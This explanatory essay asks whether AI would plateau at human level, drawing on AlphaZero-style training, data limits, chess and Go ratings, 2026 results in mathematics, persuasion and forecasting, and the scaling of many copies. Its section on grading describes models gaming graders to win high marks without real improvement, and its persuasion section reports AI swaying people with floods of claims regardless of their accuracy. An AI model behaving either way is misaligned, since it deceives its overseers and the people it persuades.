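Copying a skill is much easier than inventing it. Schoolchildren learn calculus in a year or two, though it took humanity thousands of years to invent. Text is a compressed record of what people have found out about the world, so a model that learns from text gets all of that with very little compute. To go beyond the record, it has to make discoveries itself, and each one takes much more compute. On this view, AI would still improve beyond human level, but far more slowly.

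How strong the cap is depends on how cheaply a system can find out whether a new idea works. In board games this costs almost nothing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by repeating a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore the most promising continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
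3. The program plays many games against itself, choosing its moves by search.
4. Training then moves the network's first guess closer to the move that the search chose, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of search, which therefore starts from a higher level.

Distillation trains a fast network to reproduce the results of a slow search. AlphaZero repeated a loop of search and distillation without using human games, so its play wasn't limited to the human level, and developers could make it stronger by using more compute for the loop. Shah and colleagues cite a study of similar programs in which extra search during play could smoothly replace some of the training.

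The loop works because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine the winner from the rules. A company testing whether a drug is safe has neither advantage. The method leaves gaps even in Go. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the 2025 survey, told Live Science that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. He thinks this is because the networks represent concepts piecemeal and need vast amounts of data to do even that.

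Developers have extended the idea to language models through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model writes many solutions to a math or programming problem. A program compares each answer with the known one, or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model can learn a method that no person has written down, because the program checks only the result.

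This doesn't work if the model never succeeds. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a thousand attempts give it only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing anything to learn from. Training on easier problems first can help, but someone has to supply them. Many valuable tasks, such as drafting a wise law, also can't be checked automatically the way code can be checked with tests.

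Test-time compute provides a further source of training material. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in a hundred attempts 63% of the time, and at least once in five hundred attempts 99% of the time. A developer can keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. That model might solve the same problem on the first attempt 10% of the time, so the developer can use the hundred attempts on a harder problem. This process is much like AlphaZero's training loop, with written reasoning in place of moves.

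This all depends on recognising the correct solution. Voting isn't enough, because if only 1% of attempts are correct, the right answer could easily lose to a common mistake. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's models plateau fairly quickly as test-time compute increases, and conclude that adding more of it would not by itself take an AGI to ASI. They consider that more plausible for the full loop, in which each model learns from the best work of the one before. How far that loop can go outside mathematics and programming is probably the most important unknown in the argument about single systems.

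### Running out of text

The best models already learn from a large share of the useful text people have written, and people do not write new text as fast as models grow. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade.

The effect is easiest to see in a scaling law that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

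L = E + a · N^(−p) + b · D^(−q)

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and a, b, p and q are constants. If D stops growing, a larger model can shrink only the middle term, so the error can never fall below E + b · D^(−q).

A developer who wants the best result for a given amount of compute should increase model size and training data in roughly equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the data. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a developer would need more than 50 times as much data after five years. Using pictures, audio and video postpones a data shortage. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 analysis that counted these sources and concluded that a lack of data would not stop training runs from growing before 2030.

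After that, and to some extent already, models have to produce their own data. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and can get worse. That output contains nothing about the world that the model did not already have, but checking it adds new information. For example, when a proof checker rejects nine attempts and accepts the tenth, the accepted proof carries information that the model lacked at the start.

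Simulations can also supply data, and more compute lets them produce more of it. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of computer-generated tasks in which several agents interacted. The rules were simple, and most of the difficulty came from the other agents' behaviour. Ordinary use of AI also supplies data, because millions of people give models problems and react to the answers.

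Genewein and colleagues expect that the data shortage could slow progress without stopping it, as long as compute keeps growing. That seems right for fields with good simulators or automatic checks. In fields such as the interpretation of history, where human writing is the only good source of training data, more compute helps much less, and a model could stay near the level of the best human writers for a long time.

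### Forming new concepts

Even with unlimited data, AI might be unable to think in concepts that people have not already invented. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner and trace it to Lerchner's paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026).

That paper is about consciousness. It starts from the claim that computation is not a physical process in its own right, since a voltage in a chip counts as a 1 only because someone has decided to read it that way. Lerchner calls whoever does this a mapmaker and argues that a mapmaker must be capable of experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which examines the argument, reads it as aimed mainly at the idea that machines can be conscious. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) concludes that computers often presuppose the concepts people credit them with generating, which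 bears more directly on the question of a ceiling.

Lerchner's argument would imply a limit on ability only if discovering a useful new concept required having experiences. But even if Lerchner is entirely right about consciousness, a computer could still find a pattern that predicts the world better than any concept people have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) suggests that AlphaGo may have done this in Go, basing a surprising move on a general concept that people had not thought of and still have not identified.

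Genewein and colleagues are less impressed by such moves. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. They think AI's achievements so far, including its proofs, belong mostly to the first two kinds. AlphaGo explored a game that people had invented, whereas quantum theory and relativity created new ways of describing nature.

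They support the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. This is surely true, but no person of that time could have done it either. Humanity needed more than two centuries, many scientists and much better instruments. A fair test would also give the model instruments and time, and the thought experiment provides little evidence about whether it would fail that test.

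Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer version, in which an AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity. In 2025 he thought that no system could do it and that "there's still something missing". In February 2026 he limited the information to what was known by 1911, four years before Einstein finished the theory, and treated success as a sign of AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Genewein and colleagues treat it as a test for ASI instead. Almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed it, so an AI that fails could still be far above the median person. The test is therefore more useful for confirming exceptional ability than for locating a ceiling.

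General relativity is a well-chosen case, as Zahavy (2026) explains in *LLMs can't jump*. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction from them. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that AI is very good at finding patterns in data and is rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for the jump. Finding patterns would not have been enough in 1911, because few observations suggested that a new theory of gravity was needed. Zahavy wrote this in January 2026, before AI's largest successes in mathematics, but those successes don't refute the argument, since a proof starts from principles that people have already chosen.

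Researchers can now run experiments of this type on a small scale. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Researchers can't use it for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was well known by then, but they could see whether such a model anticipates later discoveries. A model with a 1911 cut-off would have less training text, and its developers would have to exclude every preface and footnote added later, since a single one could reveal the answer.

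Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher whose work Genewein and colleagues discuss, gives a different reason to expect trouble. People take in and share information far more slowly than they can process it internally, so they have to compress the world into simple concepts. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data has less need to compress, and might never learn to. But it could just as well form concepts that are different from human ones and more detailed. Shah and colleagues point to AlphaFold, whose grasp of proteins they consider far better than any person's.

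If the barrier is real, AI could get around it by learning from raw measurements and testing its ideas on the world. But new physical concepts need experiments, and more compute doesn't speed up chemical reactions or living cells. A single system's understanding might then improve only as fast as laboratory work allows, and more slowly than compute grows. This slowdown would start at the limits of human knowledge, well above the level of a median person.

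### Grading work that people cannot judge

Every training method needs a way to tell better work from worse. Human experts can judge a model's work while the model is less capable than they are. Once it surpasses them, they may reject a good answer because they can't follow it, or accept a bad one because it is persuasive. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. In the milder case, training stops improving the model because the grades no longer contain useful information. In the worse case, the model gets better at earning high grades but no better at the task. Stronger optimisation makes the worse case more likely, because a more capable system searches more widely and is more likely to find whatever the grader overlooks.

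People can often check work that they could not have done. A mathematician can follow a proof that took someone else ten years to find, and a computer can check a formal proof that no human has read. Competition is another way to test ability, because nobody needs to understand a chess engine's moves to see that it beats all the others. Engines have therefore kept improving for decades after the best human players could no longer judge them. AI can also help people grade by pointing out errors or writing new, harder tests.

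Each of these has a limit. A proof checker can verify whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem matters. Competition shows only who is better at that particular game. A very broad goal such as scientific progress would be hard to achieve by a trick, but results come slowly and depend partly on luck. An AI that helps a human grader may have the same blind spots as the AI being graded. Genewein and colleagues regard a practical test of general ability above human level as an unsolved problem, and they consider it a serious possibility that a crisis in evaluation will slow AI down.

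The problem would limit some abilities more than others. Skills that a computer can check would continue to improve, while skills that depend on expert opinion, such as political judgement, might stay close to what the experts can recognise. Genewein and colleagues add that people might fail to notice an ASI, because everyday tasks would not reveal what it could do and existing tests could not measure it. If scores levelled off near human level, it might be because AI had stopped improving or because the tests could no longer detect the improvement.

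## What happened in fields where AI passed human experts

Experts become poor judges of AI once it surpasses them, but some fields have ways to measure performance without their judgment. Of these fields, chess has the longest record. Its games have clear results, so we can use them to see whether AI stopped at human level.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how they will score against each other. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

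1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, with half a point for a draw. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, found that computers took 49 years to cross this range. A program from about 1957 played like a beginner, and in 2006 the engine Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above any human rating before or since. By July 2020 the best engine had reached 3558. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not show which player was stronger overall.

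Engines therefore gained about 43 points a year on the way from beginner to best human and about 47 a year over the next 14 years, with no pause at human level. By the formula, a player with Carlsen's record rating would score about two points in a hundred games against the 2020 engine. These figures are rough, because the ratings from the 1950s have no good source and engines are rated mainly on games against other engines. Progress may have slowed toward 2020, since DeepMind's AlphaZero was already near 3500 in 2017, but 3500 is some 600 points above the best human.

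Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of human beginners to that of the best players. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), they were better than beginners by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the highest-ranked player, Ke Jie. Five months later, DeepMind revealed a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie had played. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points, which chess engines took almost eight years to gain.

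In both histories, AI spent decades within the range of human ability and then kept improving past the best humans, which counts against the idea that the range is narrow. AI moved through the human range much faster in image classification, where AI Impacts (2020) found that it took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

The number of years chess took is a poor guide to the future, though, because compute now grows much faster than it did when chess programs were improving. If hardware got 1.5 times better each year from 1957 to 2006, it gave chess programs about 400 million times more compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases that much in less than nine years. This comparison leaves out better chess algorithms, which would make the factor larger, and nobody knows whether general ability needs a similar factor. But it suggests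 that AI could cross the human range within a decade or so even if that range is wide.

### Open problems, codes and diagnoses

Mathematics has no Elo scale, but solving a famous open problem is a harder test than beating one expert, because a whole field has failed to solve it.

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof that a computer can check followed the next day (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution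 of prime numbers.

In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in linear time (time proportional to the size of the network) without using random choices, which researchers had wanted for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then verified, simplified and clarified its work.

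Something similar happened in cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

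These are strong results. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and specialists had tried for 35 years to prove local smoothing before OpenAI's models proved it themselves. On local smoothing, AI did better than a large group of experts, but this wasn't quite the contest in the definition of ASI, because the specialists were also busy with other work and the models could build on everything the specialists had published.

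A list of successes also leaves out the failures. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gives an idea of the success rate. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported in June that the best model solved six or seven problems out of ten. Stronger models had arrived by the autumn. But AI can evidently solve some problems that no person has solved while failing on others that one mathematician can solve, so there is no single date at which it passes human experts in mathematics.

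In medicine, Microsoft tested an AI system called MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

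The lead was still large on the typical cases, at 33 points instead of 47. We can conclude less about specialists from this comparison, because they would know more than a generalist about rare diseases in their own field. The simulation also left out much of a physician's job, such as examining a patient who describes symptoms badly. The result is good evidence that AI can reason from findings to a diagnosis better than a typical generalist, but much weaker evidence that it could run a ward.

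### Persuasion

Chess and mathematics may be unusual in leaving so much room above the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will have effects on the scale of electricity or the internet, spread over decades. As part of that case, they suggest that trained people are already close to the limit in tasks such as forecasting and persuasion, where some error is unavoidable. They predicted that AI would not do much better than such people, particularly teams with some software to help them, at forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

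Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, well ahead of every group of people:

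| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then did about one point better, which could be chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's.

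The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so part of the AI's skill may be overwhelming people with claims, true or not.

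In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. People may well be near the limit of what 50 words can do, but conversations with AI can be longer. A speaker in the same room, or a friend, might do better than a stranger typing. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The experiments also don't settle the prediction about self-interest, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

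### Forecasting

In forecasting the idea of a limit is easier to make precise. The Brier score measures error as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and lower is better. Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with an 80% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average, and one who says 70% scores 0.17. A substantial mistake therefore makes little difference to the score, and nobody can get below 0.16. But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can know. Someone who has seen an unpublished poll might put it at 95%, and would then face a floor of less than 0.05.

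The newest comparison is from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which pits its best human forecasters against AI bots. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that actually occurred. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average score of the ten best bots as a team against ten professionals:

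| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

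Results on another test, ForecastBench, are similar. Its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, had projected that AI would match superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, in November 2026. In July the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems probably had. But it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

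AI has caught up with top forecasters but has not clearly passed them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far. The critique *ai is not normal technology* counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false. That looks reasonable for persuasion by text but premature for forecasting.

It is also too early to call this a ceiling. The bots were far behind in mid-2025 and have been level for only two seasons. The 95% range for their score in spring 2026 was also wide, from −4.9 to +2.4, so they could have had a real lead of two points that went undetected.

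Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide another clue. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters in August and found none, human or AI, that reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. This could be because the price is close to the best anyone can do with public information. It could also be because many systems copy it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. (Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.)

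Without such help, averaging language models' forecasts does much worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that such an average had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market, so the models were well above the lowest achievable error. This is probably because traders learn from each other's bets and bring in new information, whereas each model answered once and alone. The best bots search for news and combine several models, which may explain much of their progress. They should eventually beat the market if they can find facts that traders have missed. Otherwise, AI forecasting will stop close to the best human performance because the remaining error is mostly luck.

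### False plateaus

A forecast can be checked against what happened, but most AI benchmarks rely on an answer key that people wrote. A mistake in the key can look like a limit on AI.

Suppose experts write the key to a test and get 90% of the answers right. A model that always agrees with the experts would score 100%, while one that is always right would score 90%, because its answers would differ from the key wherever the experts made a mistake. If several developers' models went from expert level toward perfection, their scores would all end up near 90%, and readers of the leaderboard would think that progress had stopped.

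Something like this has happened in programming. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check the repairs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. A model could not raise its score on those tasks by programming better.

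Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks to see how often they stop distinguishing between the best models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are alike but well below that, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model might end. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best model and the fifth-best, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. S is near 1 when the scores are almost the same. It was at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

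The count of "about half" is rough because it depends a lot on how Akhtar and colleagues measure uncertainty. If the best model gets 92% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 90%, the ordinary uncertainty in the gap is 0.4 points, so the lead is clear and S is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues treat the benchmark as if it had only 100 questions, the square root of the real number, so that very large benchmarks do not distort the results. The uncertainty is then 4 points and S is 0.78. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

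The index also uses the best model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. A high value could mean that models have mastered the task, that they are all stuck at the same point, or that the benchmark is too small to show a difference. It isn't evidence of a limit at human level without a closer look at the questions.

Researchers can often find the cause of a plateau by checking the answers that were marked wrong. If independent experts agree with the models' answers, the answer key is wrong. First Proof doesn't use a fixed key. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that, for the batch of problems tested in October, about 30 expert referees were to judge each solution without knowing which system wrote it. This works as long as experts can still follow the solutions.

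If the answers really are wrong, the task itself may leave no room for improvement. The new spanning-tree algorithm is an extreme case. Any method has to read every link in the network at least once, so no system, however intelligent, will find one whose running time grows more slowly than the network. A plateau there means the problem is solved, although AI could still find a version that runs faster by some constant factor.

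Missing feedback is harder to detect. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that good results on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. If they win, forecasters can see whether the market crashes, but not whether it would have crashed had the Democrats lost. Neither people nor AI can learn much from such questions, so AI might stay close to human level on them for a long time even though it could do better.

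A plateau reflects a real limit of the AI systems when the answer key is sound, feedback is plentiful and somebody else does better. The averaged language models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* meet these conditions, but better-designed bots already do much better than simple averaging. None of these fields offers a clear case of AI reaching expert level and then staying there for years because of its own limits. Forecasting comes closest, but AI has been at expert level there for only a few months.

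### From separate fields to general ability

A chess engine's rating measures only how well it plays chess. The results of 2026 are better evidence about breadth, because most came from general-purpose models. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok with written instructions, and the ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm came from the same kind of model that people use to draft emails. It would be a strange coincidence if fields as different as cryptanalysis and fundraising had each needed a separate breakthrough.

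But researchers test AI where tasks are short, fit into text and are easy to score, which is also where AI learns best, so these fields are not a random sample of human work. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on managing a hospital for five years or rebuilding trust between two governments. Even a long list of victories in well-measured fields could therefore leave out most of what an ASI would have to do.

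The debaters and physicians worked alone, so beating them shows that AI outperforms individual experts. The open problems in mathematics are the only cases here where AI succeeded after an entire research community had failed. A system that can solve problems may still be poor at choosing which ones deserve attention, since it can take decades to see whether a choice was good.

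## What many copies of a human-level system could do together

Suppose that no later model was more intelligent than the first human-level AGI. As long as effective compute kept growing, the AGI's owners could still run more copies of it every year. Whether AI as a whole stayed at human level would then depend on how many copies they could run and what those copies could achieve together.

### How many copies

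The number of instances is the compute available for running them divided by the compute each one needs. If the available compute grows by a factor g each year and the need per instance by a factor h, the number after t years is

N(t) = N(0) · (g/h)^t

In the example from Genewein and colleagues, g is 10 and h is 1, so 1,000 instances become 100 million in five years, or one million at 100 times the speed. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

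| Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth in need per instance | Instances after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 times | none | 9.8 billion |
| 10 times | none | 100 million |
| 4 times | none | 1 million |
| 10 times | 3 times | 410,000 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 4,200 |

If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still provide roughly fourfold growth. The rows in which each copy needs more compute are less plausible, because developers would have little reason to pay for the extra compute if models had stopped improving. But they might let each copy reason for longer in return for small gains, especially if their competitors did the same.

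The top row comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than people's. That is about 25-fold growth a year, enough for 1,000 instances to outnumber the world's population within five years. However, the paper lists smarter models among the causes of this growth, so part of it might disappear if models stopped getting smarter.

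An instance can also work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so even 410,000 instances would work as many hours as 1.7 million staff. In the most pessimistic row, the owner would have the equivalent of a company with about 18,000 employees, which would be useful but would not begin a new stage of history.

Running copies a hundred times faster is harder than running a hundred times as many, although the arithmetic treats the two as equally easy. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Speeding up a copy requires faster chips, or spreading the copy over more chips, which then lose time exchanging data. Running another copy requires only more of the same chips.

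### What copies can do that human staff cannot

An AI's owner can copy a system together with everything it has learned, whereas a hospital that wants another surgeon as good as its best one may have to train somebody for more than a decade. Genewein and colleagues describe how an owner could train one instance as a specialist, run as many copies as customers want, and stop them later without losing anything. The owner could also save a system halfway through a project and let ten copies continue in different directions. Each copy would already know all the work so far, so nobody would have to brief it as they would a new member of a human team.

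Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each handle a different legal case, and a program works out how each copy's parameters should change to improve its work. Because the copies are identical, the program can average these changes and apply the result to all of them, so that every copy learns from all 1,000 cases. Lawyers in a firm have to share lessons through meetings and memos. Today, developers usually fix a model's parameters once training ends, so its copies share lessons mainly through written notes or the training of the next model. Recordings of another copy's work may not be enough if they leave out information that copy used, just as a model can draw the wrong lesson from doctors' prescriptions when it can't see the test results.

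An owner can change a copy's speed to suit the work, within the limits of the hardware. A copy waiting for a laboratory result can stop and resume a month later where it left off, and it costs the owner almost nothing while stopped.

Communication is the other large difference. A human manager can listen properly to perhaps a dozen people, so large organisations need layers of managers, each of whom passes on a summary and loses some of the detail. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. But if 10,000 copies each send a 500-word report, the recipient has five million words to read, about as many as in 50 long books, and current models are weak at handling very long contexts.

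With these advantages, an owner could assemble and reorganise a group of copies much faster than any employer could build a company, though the advantages would not make any individual copy better at thinking.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

In most projects, some steps can't start until others have finished. If p is the share of the work that copies can split among themselves, N copies finish sooner than one copy by a factor of

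1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers with many processors. The term 1 − p is the time for the sequential part, which stays the same however many copies there are. The term p/N is the time for everything else, which shrinks as more copies share it. If a project would take one copy 100 days and ten of those days are sequential, no number of copies can finish it in less than ten days. The table shows how quickly extra copies stop helping:

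| Share of work in sequence | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.3 times faster | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times faster | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times faster | 500 times | 999 times |

Higher speed also shortens the sequential part of a project. If a tenth of the project is sequential, 100 million copies at normal speed finish it ten times sooner than one copy. A million copies at 100 times the speed, which use the same amount of compute in the original example, finish it 1,000 times sooner. So for a single difficult project, extra speed helps far more than extra copies, though it doesn't shorten laboratory experiments.

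A group of copies can sometimes avoid waiting for a result by preparing for every possible one. Suppose each step of a project has two possible outcomes, and the outcome determines what to do next. To prepare for every combination of outcomes over ten steps, the group needs 1,024 copies, each working on a different branch. For 20 steps, it needs more than a million. Each further step doubles the number, so even an enormous group can skip only a short chain of steps this way.

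### When agents get in each other's way

Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of working together. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a blog essay, applies a formula from a 1998 book by Neil Gunther, who studied computers whose processors had to keep telling each other about changes in shared memory:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

C is how much faster N workers are than one, σ is the sequential share of the work, and κ is the extra work needed to keep each pair of workers up to date with each other. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law. If, for illustration, σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.0001, the fastest team has about 95 members and works 8.4 times as fast as one worker. A team of 1,000 is only five times as fast as one worker, and a team of 10,000 is slightly slower than one.

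Large groups are hard to coordinate because so many pairs of members might need to communicate, about 50 million in a group of 10,000. Companies avoid most of this communication by dividing people into departments that need to know little about each other, and groups of AI agents can do the same. But somebody has to work out how to divide the work so that the parts fit together at the end.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a milder loss in the essay *Swarm scaling*. Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as one agent to perform equally well, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*. Each member wrote about half as much as the lone agent, so the team could finish in about half the time if all four worked at once. More generally, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth only three to five times as many tokens from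 one agent. Economists find similar losses in groups of people and call them "stepping on toes".

If Ord's estimate held at every scale, 100 million copies working on one problem would be about 6,600 to 390,000 times as productive as one copy. If the number of copies grew tenfold each year, the group's productivity would grow three- to fivefold each year. That is much slower than the growth in copies, but it would continue as long as copies were added, whereas Amdahl's law sets a limit. Applying the estimate to 100 million copies is a very long extrapolation, and the right formula surely differs from task to task. Copies that answer separate questions for separate clients hardly interfere with each other, so 100 million of them do close to 100 million times the work of one.

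### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks in which an agent has to act, see what happens and adjust its plan. They organised the teams in four ways. Members of independent teams never communicated, and a final step simply joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a coordinator who assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion.

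Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and the same total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score:

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
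| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. The small differences for command-line tasks and software could easily be chance, since Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks of each kind per arrangement. The differences for finance and Minecraft are much too large to be chance.

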